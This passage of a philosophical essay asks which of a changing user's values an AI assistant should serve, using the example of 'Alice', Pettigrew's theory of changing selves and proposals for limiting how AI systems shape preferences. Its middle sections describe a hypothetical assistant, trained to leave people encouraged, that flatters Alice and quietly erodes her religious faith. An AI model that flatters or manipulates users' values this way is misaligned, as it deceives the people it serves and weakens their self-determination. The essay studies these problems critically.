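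Dresser's point about mistaken predictions, like Paul's argument about vampires, counts more against holding Alice to the donations than to the diet, because she has ordered plenty of burgers after bad days and knows how she feels the next morning. Psychiatric self-binding directives ask for treatment during a later episode of illness even if the person objects at the time, and many people who write them can also draw on their experience of earlier episodes.

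Instructions can be unreliable even when the people giving them know what they want. At a meeting of the President's Council on Bioethics, *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), Dresser described a study in which dialysis patients wrote directives in case they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, then said how strictly doctors should follow them. Only a third wanted strict obedience, while another third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and the rest wanted them to ignore the directive altogether. In a different study, relatives who could consult an older person's directive were no better at guessing that person's wishes than relatives who could not. An assistant with a perfect record of Alice's words might still misjudge how firmly she meant them. It could avoid some of these errors by asking her how firmly she means a rule when she makes it.

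Elster later became more sceptical about self-binding, at least in politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip telling him that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view that constitutions are essentially a way for a people to bind itself. He notes that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

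Elster was writing about constitutions, whereas a woman who sets her own diet rule binds only herself. But other people may have an interest in what an assistant enforces. If Alice's church gave its members an assistant with donations already set up and a promise never to cancel them, the church would be binding Alice, even if she had ticked a box to agree. A company that sells "commitment" features that also keep people subscribed would likewise be binding its customers.

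### When holding is defensible

These arguments allow Holding when the user has explicitly asked for it, for a narrow set of choices and a limited time, and can still withdraw, though slowly.

A user who explicitly asks to be held to a commitment has foreseen that they may later want something else, and has said what the assistant should do then. An assistant should not infer such a request just because someone used to want something. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that its developers trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Charlie never asked to be held to those patterns, so the chatbot is not honoring a commitment by encouraging them.

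Keeping a commitment to a narrow domain limits both how much users can restrict their later selves and how much the assistant has to interpret. "No takeaways after ten at night" needs less interpretation than "keep me healthy". An expiry date matters because people do not reliably notice that they have changed. Dresser told the Council about studies that asked older people every year about their treatment preferences. The answers varied, and many people did not know that theirs had changed. Ulysses's commitment also had a natural expiry date, since his crew untied him once they were out of earshot of the Sirens.

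A slow exit does the most to answer the argument from consent, because Alice can still cancel her commitment, though not instantly. It also helps distinguish a lapse from a change of values. Suppose she can cancel her diet rule at any time, but the cancellation takes effect a day later. At midnight she is deciding about tomorrow's burger, and in the table she prefers skipping it by 3.3 to 3.0. If she is only tempted, she has no reason to cancel. Now suppose she has come to care less about her health, so skipping is worth 7 to her instead of 10. A day ahead, the burger scores 3.0 and skipping scores 2.3, so she cancels, and the next evening the assistant orders whatever she likes. Real people do not discount this neatly, and some would need a longer wait. The wait also must not decide the matter by itself. Alice would lose only one meal, but for the Jehovah's Witness a day's delay would amount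 to a refusal.

Alice's instruction mostly meets these standards. She gave it explicitly and foresaw her own objection, but she set no end date or way to cancel. The assistant should have suggested a term of about three months, with a day's notice to cancel, and asked whether she wanted any exceptions. If she agreed, it could decline to order the burger at midnight, as long as it can keep to the rule while she argues with it. It should tell her that she can cancel the rule from tomorrow, and it should not stop her from phoning the restaurant.

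The case for enforcing her instruction about the church is much weaker. It was just as explicit, but it covers a tenth of her income for the rest of her life, and she meant it to be irrevocable. An assistant should not accept such an instruction from her at thirty. It could offer instead to ask her each year whether to renew the donations, which would have given Alice a chance to mention her doubts long before she was forty. If the assistant has only the original instruction to go on, Holding can justify at most a waiting period of perhaps a month. Because she has been thinking about this for years, the month will probably change nothing, and the payments should then stop, apart from any pledge that others relied on. The wait would be more useful if she had asked to cancel in the week after her father's funeral. Even then, the assistant should set the money aside during that month instead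 of paying it to the church, so that she can still decide where it goes.

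## The case for resisting changes the assistant caused

So far, Alice has lost her faith mostly through her own life and reading. Suppose instead that the assistant caused much of the change. Alice is a hospital doctor who starts talking to it most evenings when she is thirty-seven. It praises every extra project she takes on and suggests that she apply to run her department. When she wants to practise for the interview on a Sunday morning, it agrees without mentioning that she once asked it to keep that time free for church. It sympathizes with her doubts about God but rarely tells her how a believer might answer them. Nobody meant to make her less religious, but the assistant's training rewarded it for leaving people encouraged. At forty she is ambitious, no longer believes, and is happy about both. She asks it to cancel her donations and find her a bigger job.

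### Three ways to resist

Resisting can mean that the assistant avoids causing changes in Alice's values, that it refuses to count the changes it caused as evidence of what she wants, or that it tries to reverse them. People can consistently accept one of these policies and reject the others. For example, parents who pushed their son into law should probably have left him alone. But if he has come to love the work, it would be odd for them to keep planning for the marine biologist he once wanted to be, and odder still to scheme to get him out of law.

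Refusing to count a change can also mean two things. The company can leave Alice's new contentment out of the evidence it uses to train and evaluate the assistant, which does her no harm. Or the assistant can disregard her new values when she asks for something, which could harm her a great deal. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a proposal by Everitt and colleagues for a recommender that serves people according to the preferences they would have had if they had never used it. Such a system gains nothing by changing anyone's tastes. But if Alice's assistant worked this way, it might keep planning as if she still went to church. That resembles Holding, but Holding requires the user to ask to be held to a commitment, and Alice didn't ask.

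### Profiting from the change

One argument for Resisting is that a system should not benefit from changing the standard people judge it by. A salesman who can rewrite his own targets will always meet them, so his employer learns nothing about how well he sells.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) raises a similar problem for utilitarians, who judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian sees no loss in denying the fox the grapes, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion does little to justify keeping them from him. Similarly, Alice's happiness at forty can't show that three years of encouragement were good for her if the encouragement also shaped her idea of a good life.

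It also doesn't follow that the encouragement was bad for Alice. The argument is about evidence, and it supports leaving her contentment out of the assistant's training. It gives no reason to make her devout again, since the company can stop counting a change as a success without undoing it. The argument also doesn't rule out changes that nobody profits from. Ashton and Franklin mention a method by Farquhar and colleagues that stops a system from changing preferences as a means to its own ends. An assistant built this way could still gradually weaken Alice's faith as a by-product of helping her with interviews.

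### Where a value came from

Another argument starts from Alice's autonomy. To be autonomous is "to govern oneself", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On historical accounts of autonomy, whether a value is someone's own depends partly on how they came to have it. Two people could have the same values and be equally content with them, but if one of them acquired those values under hypnosis, they may be less that person's own.

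John Christman proposed an account of this kind in 1991, and Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. On his account, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman (1993) extends the account from desires to values and character traits in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele.

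Alice paid attention to her growing ambition, since she wrote the applications herself. She did not notice what was happening to her Sundays, so Christman's test depends on whether she would have resisted if she had. At thirty-seven she would probably have asked for her Sundays back, but at thirty-nine she might not have minded. Christman admits that hypothetical tests are a problem for his account, because irrelevant accidents could affect the answer. He also says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods. Alice might likewise be glad of her ambition and resent the flattery that fed it. The assistant would then have good reason to stop flattering her, but hardly to take away the ambition.

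The historical argument can also count against the values that a resisting assistant would restore. If Alice's parents took her to church long before she could think about its influence on her, her faith may be no more likely to pass Christman's test than her loss of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems shape preferences, argues similarly that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention helps to limit manipulation, but that when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, leaving those people as they were may do nothing for their agency.

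### Ammann on legitimate change

In a series of essays on AI and changing values, Nora Ammann tries to say which changes are legitimate without judging the values people end up with. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) first distinguishes replacing a value from developing or refining one. Anna replaces a value when she changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and gives up meat. Bob develops a new value when he comes to value compassion while still valuing courage as much as before. Clara, who used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, refines this value when she decides it also rules out misleading people by other means.

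Alice has replaced her faith. Her ambition might be a new value alongside her old concern for patients, or a refinement of that concern if she now thinks good doctors should also improve how their hospitals run. An assistant has more reason to look closely at a replacement, because the user has given up an old value and may no longer be inclined to defend it. But manipulation could produce any of these changes, so an assistant can't use the distinction to tell which are legitimate.

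Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by looking at self-determination. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she treats a change as illegitimate if something significantly impedes people's ability to determine the process for themselves and correct its course. Elsewhere in the series, she imagines a man who finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, and who keeps going to concerts until he loves it. She also imagines a woman who comes to love jazz only because she joined a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to instil that love in its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann is less sure what to say about someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender keeps serving videos about it.

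Alice's loss of faith is most like the recommender case. Nobody coerced her, and she could have gone back to church at any time. But she could hardly correct the assistant's influence on her faith if she didn't know about it.

Ammann thinks AI systems can fail people by causing illegitimate changes to their values or by preventing legitimate ones. In her example, an assistant might, without malice, get better at predicting what she wants to eat by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. A recommender systems researcher who commented on her essay objects that systems do not always gain by making people predictable. The researcher adds that even a completely benevolent company would face the underlying problem, because it is hard to specify which changes are legitimate.

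An assistant could prevent a legitimate change by suggesting only hobbies that fit the values it has on file, so its user rarely comes across anything new. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a related danger called value collapse, in which people drift from a rich set of values towards thin objectives that are easy to optimise. For instance, if the assistant measured Alice's progress in promotions, she might gradually stop noticing what promotions don't reflect.

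Resisting changes the assistant caused protects people from illegitimate changes but makes the assistant more likely to prevent legitimate ones. For example, books can change people's values, so an assistant determined never to change Alice's would have to keep her away from many of them.

### Teachers, therapists and the missing baseline

People often pay others to change them. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender that blocked changes people wish for could trap them in preferences they do not want. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Kanwal and Tran go further and say that influence is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They would limit how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from a baseline, rather than forbid all movement.

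The mushroom example suggests that an assistant may change its users as long as it has their permission. Permission is a good test when people know what they want to become, but they can also agree to a process without knowing where it will lead, as when a woman starts therapy to save her marriage and ends up leaving it. Few people would say that a good therapist had wronged her, or that the therapist should now try to restore her attachment to her husband. But she knew she was in therapy, saw the therapist for perhaps an hour a week, and could expect the treatment to end. Alice, by contrast, thought she was getting help with her career, and she used the assistant most evenings for three years.

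Sometimes a user has no earlier value for an assistant to leave alone. Ammann argues that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they have to form new values as they go. When a job running the department comes up, Alice may have no view on whether she wants to be in charge of other people. Whatever the assistant says about the job will help to form one. Its silence could influence her too, if she takes it for doubt.

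After three years, it is also very hard to say what Alice would have valued without the assistant. She might have taken her doubts to a friend from church, or to her husband, who doesn't share her faith. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the context, so that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. This is sensible for algebra, but choosing between the friend and the husband as the comparison for Alice comes close to deciding whether she should have kept her faith.

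The commenter on Ammann's essay would judge a system's actions by the values its user would have had without it. They concede that this could block beneficial changes, but argue that it at least limits how bad the system's effects can be. Even a rough estimate of those values could reveal a problem across many users, though not what any one of them ought to believe now. For example, it could reveal that people with the assistant lost interest in religion much faster than similar people without it.

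Trying to reverse the change would probably make matters worse. The assistant had no aim concerning religion while Alice's faith was fading. To restore it, the assistant would have to make her devotion a goal and influence her until she believed again. Such deliberate steering is more worrying than the carelessness it would be meant to correct. If the assistant did this openly, she could tell it to stop. If it succeeded in secret, her new faith would have a worse origin than her unbelief, since she would believe again because a machine had decided that she should.

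### Whether endorsement can settle it

Asking Alice whether she approves of how she has changed would not reliably avoid these difficulties, because a system that changed its users thoroughly enough would always get their approval. Kanwal and Tran include a test of this kind, which they call reflective endorsement. It measures how dissatisfied people would be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. Alice passes easily, but so does the version of her who ended up sincerely content with fast food after the assistant had soothed away her worries.

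Using the preferences people start with is no better. At thirty, Alice would have vetoed almost any path out of the church, so the test would let her earlier self keep her there.

Ashton and Franklin turn to meta-preferences because they think that studying causes alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A new fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. A system that could predict its effects might warn users before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also manipulate users' meta-preferences, so that they approve of the other changes it causes. Over three years of conversations, Alice may have absorbed the idea that successful people outgrow where they came from. If so, she will naturally approve of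 having outgrown where she came from. Asking whether she approves of holding that idea raises the same problem, because the conversations may have shaped that judgment too.

Colburn makes the same point about Friedman's dishwasher, whose wish to be obedient may itself be a case of sour grapes if she lives in a society that offers little to independent-minded women. Asking what people would want if they were calm, rational and fully informed does not help much. Franklin and colleagues note that the choice of these conditions is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional. Alice may once have felt surest of God while singing, and a test that counts only what she wants in quiet deliberation would already favor her later self.

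Colburn's own account of autonomy requires independence as well as endorsement. People lack independence if their values have a covert explanation, as the fox's do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. If someone tells them why, they may find other reasons for wanting it, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames can no longer fully explain their attitude to the ice cream.

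This is more useful to an assistant than a bare request for approval, because it can tell Alice what it did and see whether she still holds her new values. The test is far from perfect. By forty she has colleagues and plans that depend on her ambition, so she will find plenty of other reasons for it, whatever caused it. The assistant can only guess how much it influenced her, and she may believe its guess too readily. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), 20 participants compared a chart of their values based on their own survey answers with one that a language model had inferred. Five of them preferred the model's version. It may have been more accurate, but their preference also suggests that a machine's account of people's values can change how they see themselves. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges a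 more general worry that accounts of autonomy based on self-reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

It is still worth asking whether users endorse how they have changed, but a refusal is more informative than approval, because an influential assistant will tend to produce approval whether or not the change was legitimate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that even in single conversations, users of the assistant Claude more often gave a thumbs-up to exchanges that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. So if Alice says she is happy with how she has changed, that is weak evidence that the change was legitimate, but dismay despite three years of encouragement would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she knew the history, had spent a few weeks without the assistant,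 and had talked to people who knew her before, though even then it might not be conclusive. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists how to distinguish genuine moral help from subtle manipulation by an AI system as an open research question.

### What the assistant should do for Alice

Alice's ambition is the easier half of her case because the assistant encouraged her openly, she asked for help with the applications, and she could have stopped at any time. But if the assistant praised her as the ablest doctor in the hospital, her ambition may rest partly on a factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran hold that a system should at least not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences, and may help reduce them where the evidence is reliable. So the assistant should give her an honest assessment of her record and her chances. If she still wants the bigger job, it should help her get it.

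Her loss of faith needs more care because she doesn't know what part the assistant played. The assistant should tell her that it said nothing when she stopped observing Sundays and that it seldom gave her a believer's answer to her doubts. It can show her the old conversations and suggest that she talk to someone who still believes. It should not start arguing for God's existence every evening or secretly add hymns to her playlists.

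After that, if she still wants the donations cancelled, the assistant should cancel them, waiting at most the month that Holding allows. Having helped cause the change doesn't give it the right to refuse. Otherwise, the more an assistant influenced its users, the less it would have to obey them.

The company has more to correct than Alice does. It should not count her satisfaction as evidence that the encouragement worked, and it should train the assistant to stop praising everything its users do. If Alice reads the old conversations and is appalled, she can ask the assistant to help her return to the church. The assistant would then be changing her values at her request, though she might sensibly prefer to ask someone else.

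## Two alternatives: weighing all of a user's selves, and a standard of good assistance

Tracking gives Alice at forty all the say over her donations, and Holding gives it to Alice at thirty. Resisting defers to Alice as she would have been without the assistant's influence, and perhaps nobody can describe that Alice. One alternative is to give every version of Alice some say. Another is to ask how a good assistant treats someone whose values change, rather than which version of her should decide.

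### A share for every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's selves at different times. The current self is its chief executive and should decide on behalf of all the members, past and future. Pettigrew came to the problem after wondering for years whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change how much he valued an evening with friends.

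His rule is to choose the option a for which this quantity is highest:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × [ Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a) ]

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values would develop. P(s if a) is the probability the person now gives to s if they choose a. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is how much their self at time i would value the result, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight given to that self. For each s, the weights add up to 1.

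The rule averages values across all of Alice's selves, because the others could complain if she relied only on her present values. It uses only her present beliefs, because all her selves want to get the facts right, so none can complain if she relies on her current best estimate.

As an illustration, suppose these invented numbers measure how much three of Alice's selves value each option.

| | Keep donating | Cancel |
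|---|---|---|
| Alice at thirty | 10 | 0 |
| Alice at forty | 2 | 8 |
| Alice at fifty, as she now expects to be | 2 | 8 |

If Alice at thirty has weight w and her other two selves share the rest, donating scores 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w, and cancelling scores 8 − 8w. The scores are equal when w is 3/8. If each self gets a third, Alice should cancel, by 5.3 to 4.7. But if she leaves out her fifty-year-old self and gives the other two half each, she should keep donating, by 6 to 4. The result therefore depends on how many selves she counts as well as on how much she respects the earliest one.

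Averaging values does not always lead to a compromise. If every self values half the donation midway between the two original options, it scores 5 whatever the weights, and one of those options always scores at least as high. But suppose the church runs a food bank, and Alice at thirty values a gift to it at 8 while her later selves value it at 7. That gift then scores higher than both original options for any w between about 0.11 and 0.71. An assistant could look for options like this without knowing the right weights, which may be the most practical lesson it can take from Pettigrew's theory.

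### Comparing one self with another

The table treats a 10 from Alice at thirty as equal to a 10 from Alice at forty. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an option by asking what gamble between the best and worst outcomes they would accept in exchange for it. This places the option on that person's own scale, but the numbers at the two ends are arbitrary. Averaging these scores across selves could therefore be like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. If Alice at thirty cared twice as intensely, her scores should be doubled, and equal weights would then favor the donations by 8 to 5.3.

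One proposal for treating the selves fairly is to score each one's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of a man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale, which raises the score of lemon ice cream although he likes it no more than before. Another proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine oneself in the other self's place and compare from there. This is hardest when a person's values have changed a great deal, which is also when the comparison matters most.

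Pettigrew's own solution is to have people compare differences in value. Alice, at forty, might judge that the value a Sunday at church has lost for her since she was thirty equals the difference in value she saw at thirty between a Sunday at church and a Sunday at work. Two such judgments are enough to put both selves on one scale. They seem easier to make than judgments of absolute intensity, but Alice has to make them from memory, and she may already underrate what church meant to her. Old conversations could remind her what she said at thirty, though perhaps not how strongly she felt it.

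Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about such numbers. People can hold values that they do not rank against each other, and a single utility score hides this. At thirty, Alice might have refused to say what chance of a promotion would make up for missing church, but the method only works if she names one.

Even with a common scale, the answer can depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. He expects to grow attached to whichever temperament he comes to think she has and, for a time, to intensely dislike the thought of the other. If he lists the outcome only as "becoming Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he lists the two temperaments separately, adopting scores 0, so he should not adopt. He proposes describing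 outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves will ever care about. To do this for Alice, an assistant would need a list of her future concerns, including some she has not thought of yet.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on the weights, so he mostly offers considerations that people may want to think about, such as gratitude. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics at a university that would not have taken her without that work. Pettigrew thinks she may give her earlier selves' wishes some weight. He compares her to Roshni, whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and who may reasonably give weight to her late grandmother's wish that she go to university. He then argues that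 people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves *owe* those selves' preferences some weight.

Unlike the grandmother, however, Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves did not change their minds either, because each kept its values until it ceased to exist. This reply works only for people who already think of Blandine as a group of selves. Someone who agrees with Korsgaard that a person has to act as one agent will say that Blandine reconsidered her own plan and wronged nobody.

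Equal weights reward people for lowering their standards, even though they may look neutral. Suppose someone can fight an oppressive system or learn to like it. If they fight, their past, present and future selves each value the result at 4. If they adapt, their past and present selves value it at only 2, but their future self values it at 9. Adapting has the higher average, 4.3 to 4. An assistant that followed this rule would have a reason to soothe Alice about her diet, as long as she ended up pleased enough.

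Pettigrew calls such results monstrous in some cases and suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to the current self's. For example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. The more fiercely his later self opposes the gift, the further its values are from his present ones and the less it counts, so under this weighting he should sign.

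This suggestion causes trouble for an assistant, because closeness depends on who is choosing. At thirty, Alice can discount the unbeliever she may become and bind herself to the donations, and at forty she can discount the believer she used to be and cancel them. Both choices follow the theory, so the assistant still has the same two conflicting instructions. Pettigrew says that the role of chief executive passes from one self to the next, which suggests that the assistant should obey Alice at forty. The theory then comes close to Tracking, except that she should also consider her other selves before she decides. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the theory in arguing against freezing people's preferences, but Fernando's agreement shows that weighing selves can also favor binding people.

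The assistant could instead set the weights itself, but it is not one of Alice's selves, and none of them appointed it to decide for them. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a similar problem for governments that steer their citizens' choices. The citizens' later approval, like Alice's approval of her ambition, may be a product of the steering.

### Choices that decide which selves will exist

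In one of Pettigrew's main examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Police training would probably make her more conformist, and she would then value police work at 10. Conservation would leave her values as they are. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7 and choose conservation if it is above.

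The 10 comes from a future Aneri who will exist only if she joins the police, so her choice helps determine which selves there are to weigh. Alice faces a similar choice when she considers running her department, since the job may turn her into someone who loves that work.

Krister Bykvist considers an even more awkward case in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). Someone knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. Bykvist argues that how someone would feel about a life they aren't leading is irrelevant to what it is prudent for them to do. So this person should ignore the married self's longing for single life, and compare how they would feel about marriage while married with how they would feel about single life while single.

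Pettigrew agrees that people's attitudes toward the option they didn't choose should not count. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first offers a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second offers a pill that makes them hate both, though chocolate slightly less, followed by the chocolate. Diners who choose the first menu will wish they had chocolate, but they will be eating something they love, so they should choose it. He and Bykvist seem to disagree about earlier selves, whose views about the later life Pettigrew also counts.

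Bykvist has since developed a standard for how well off people are at different times. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, illustrates it with a person who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. When young, this person values the adventure at 10 and the later quiet at −5. When old, they value the past adventure at −3 and the quiet at 7. Bykvist counts only each self's attitude to its own time, the 10 and the 7, though he allows that the other two values may matter to how good the whole life is.

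Moreno thinks this is appealing only because people often have no real opinion about their other selves' lives. A young person who likes grapes does not usually care whether they will eat grapes at seventy. But some people do care what their later selves do, and Moreno sees no good reason to ignore those attitudes when judging how well off people are at the time they hold them. Alice at thirty was one of these people, because she wanted her later self to keep believing. This makes it more plausible that her loss of faith was in some way bad for her younger self, but it does not show that her younger self should control the bank account.

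The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the idea of the corporation. On his time-slice view, what is rational for people to do at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. Their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's. So Alice at forty may care about her younger self's wishes as she might care about a sister's, but those wishes have no special authority over her. This seems to support Tracking for an assistant, but Hedden's view is about what is rational for Alice, and it leaves open what others owe her. If her younger self is like a sister, a promise the assistant made to that younger self might still bind it, as the Russian nobleman's wife thought her own promise bound her.

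### A standard of good assistance

Alice's preferences change for reasons other than new facts, so giving her better information would not settle which of them an assistant should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences, which shift over time and between contexts, cannot be the target for an assistant with a broad range of tasks. They add that expected utility theory, on which Pettigrew builds, does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

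One proposal is that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role. Under this proposal, a system with one narrow task can follow criteria for that task, while a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which includes leaving people's values room to grow without manipulating or restricting them. Human professions work somewhat like this. A good accountant keeps honest books, warns the client about risks, follows lawful instructions and doesn't use what she knows to influence the client's marriage. She doesn't try to satisfy the client's preferences as much as possible, and she can do all of this for a client whose values change completely.

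This makes the assistant's job easier, because it can be honest with every Alice without having to know which one is real. The ideal also covers things that no ranking of her preferences would capture, such as how the assistant should raise a subject and when it should keep quiet.

Kanwal and Tran also think a snapshot of someone's preferences is a poor target, but they want an alternative that engineers could eventually measure. They propose governing the path that a person's preferences take over time. They divide preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and longer commitments to abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but may act only in ways that satisfy five criteria.

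| Criterion | What it requires | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals, commitments and values should not conflict too much | How to measure conflict, and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back from the end, the person should not be too dissatisfied with the path | When the end is, and what could have gone differently |
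| Bounded influence | The person's preferences should stay within set limits of a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | The system should not worsen factual errors that shape preferences | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open | How to balance open options against helping now |

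Some of these criteria fit Alice's case badly on their own. The inner coherence criterion should count against an assistant that feeds her burgers while she still cares about her health. But once Alice is soothed and no longer worries about her diet, she has no such conflict, so a system could improve its score by wearing down whichever of her values gets in the way. The criterion could also penalise growth, because Callard's music student is in conflict for as long as she has to make herself sit through symphonies.

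The limit on influence also has a technical problem, because it adds up the gap between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step. If an assistant introduces Alice to jazz and she likes it for the next twenty years, the same small gap counts again each year, so a fixed limit would eventually rule out almost any lasting change. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit to control the speed of change, but as written, it caps the size of the gap at each moment, not how fast the gap grows. They present their equations as a sketch, so these faults may be easy to repair, but the problem with the baseline will be harder to fix.

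The five criteria work better together. The soothed Alice passes on coherence and endorsement, but she would probably fail on influence, and also on epistemic integrity if the assistant told her her diet was harmless. Kanwal and Tran also argue that systems with more influence should meet stronger requirements, which seems right for an assistant that someone talks to every evening.

### Who decides

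Both alternatives can seem to just rename the dispute. People who disagree about whether Alice's values at thirty should bind her at forty will also disagree about how much weight her younger self should get, or about whether a good assistant keeps its promises to younger selves. Someone has to settle these questions, and whoever does gains power over Alice.

Tracking and Holding have the same problem. In Pettigrew's terms, Tracking gives the current self a weight of 1, and Holding gives that weight to the self who made the commitment. The eight formal objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare also favor some moments of a person's life over others. When people state their weights, they can at least see what they disagree about, and sometimes they can see that they don't need to agree on the weights. In the illustration, someone who gives Alice at thirty a tenth of the weight and someone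 who gives her a third can both tell Alice to cancel.

This is a good reply to the charge that weighing is arbitrary, but a weaker one to the worry about power. An assistant that weighs selves has to estimate intensities, guess at future values and choose which selves to count, and Alice would find it hard to check any of this. Pettigrew's theory is probably safest to use if Alice sets the weights and the assistant helps her think about them.

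Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on its standards. People who disagree about God may still agree that an assistant should not lie to its users, flatter them out of their faith or keep paying a church after they have calmly told it to stop, because it is easier to agree on how to treat someone than on what that person should value. But companies now mostly write the rules for their own models, and a company that profits from users' attachment to its model is not neutral in that negotiation.

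People may also disagree about what good assistance is in the cases where Alice most needs them to agree. Her church might say that a good assistant helps people keep their vows, while a secular group might say that it never holds anyone to a religion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect different systems to follow different standards, so perhaps each group could have its own assistant. But if Alice picks the church's assistant at thirty, she has still let her younger self decide. The groups would therefore need a shared minimum standard that covers at least how users leave an assistant.

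Kanwal and Tran concede that their criteria are not the only reasonable ones, and that each open parameter reflects a value judgment. They think it is better to state such judgments openly than to hide them in a system's design, and they are right. Publishing a limit on influence would let outsiders object that it is too high, but it would not establish what the right limit is.

### What they advise for Alice

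Pettigrew also treats temptation as a lapse rather than a real change in values, so weighing all of Alice's selves does not mean giving a vote to one who wants a burger at midnight. He imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is so terrified on his deathbed that he wants a priest. Bill's values have not changed, so he should not call one. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God after standing day after day before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and a car accident on the way home leaves her dying. Her values have changed, so she may call a priest. If Alice is like Bill, she should skip the burger. But this is advice for Alice, and it leaves open whether the assistant may refuse her.

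The standard of good assistance comes closer to an answer because it depends on the role she gave the assistant. A good waiter would bring her the burger, but she asked for something like a trainer, and a good trainer would remind her of what she asked for that morning. Kanwal and Tran also allow systems to support inner coherence through commitments that align people's choices with their deeper values. A diet rule that she can cancel with a day's notice would be such a commitment, and it would keep her options open.

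For the donations, the two alternatives lead to mostly the same result as Tracking. Her younger self's values are now far from her own, and at forty she has probably gained little from the money she gave away, so neither closeness nor gratitude adds much weight to the old instruction. The assistant might mention the food bank and any pledge, then cancel the donations. If the assistant did much to weaken her faith, it may already have broken the limit on influence, but Kanwal and Tran's criteria are for choosing how a system will behave and don't cover how it should make amends.

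The advice differs more if Alice wants to leave medicine. Her younger selves gave up years of evenings and weekends to train, and she still has the income and skills from that work. On Pettigrew's account, she should give their wishes some weight, though perhaps very little to the devout Alice's wishes about the church. A tracking assistant would help her resign as readily as it cancelled the donations. An assistant that took all her selves seriously might first ask whether she has considered a job that still uses her training. If she says she has, it should help her write her resignation letter.

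## Why no simple objective settles which values count

Developers who train an assistant usually choose a quantity for it to maximise, and that choice determines, even if unintentionally, which of a user's values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight seemingly reasonable quantities for serving someone whose preferences change. In simple examples, each one either rewards the assistant for influence the person may not want or leads it to do nothing.

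### A decision process in which the rewards can change

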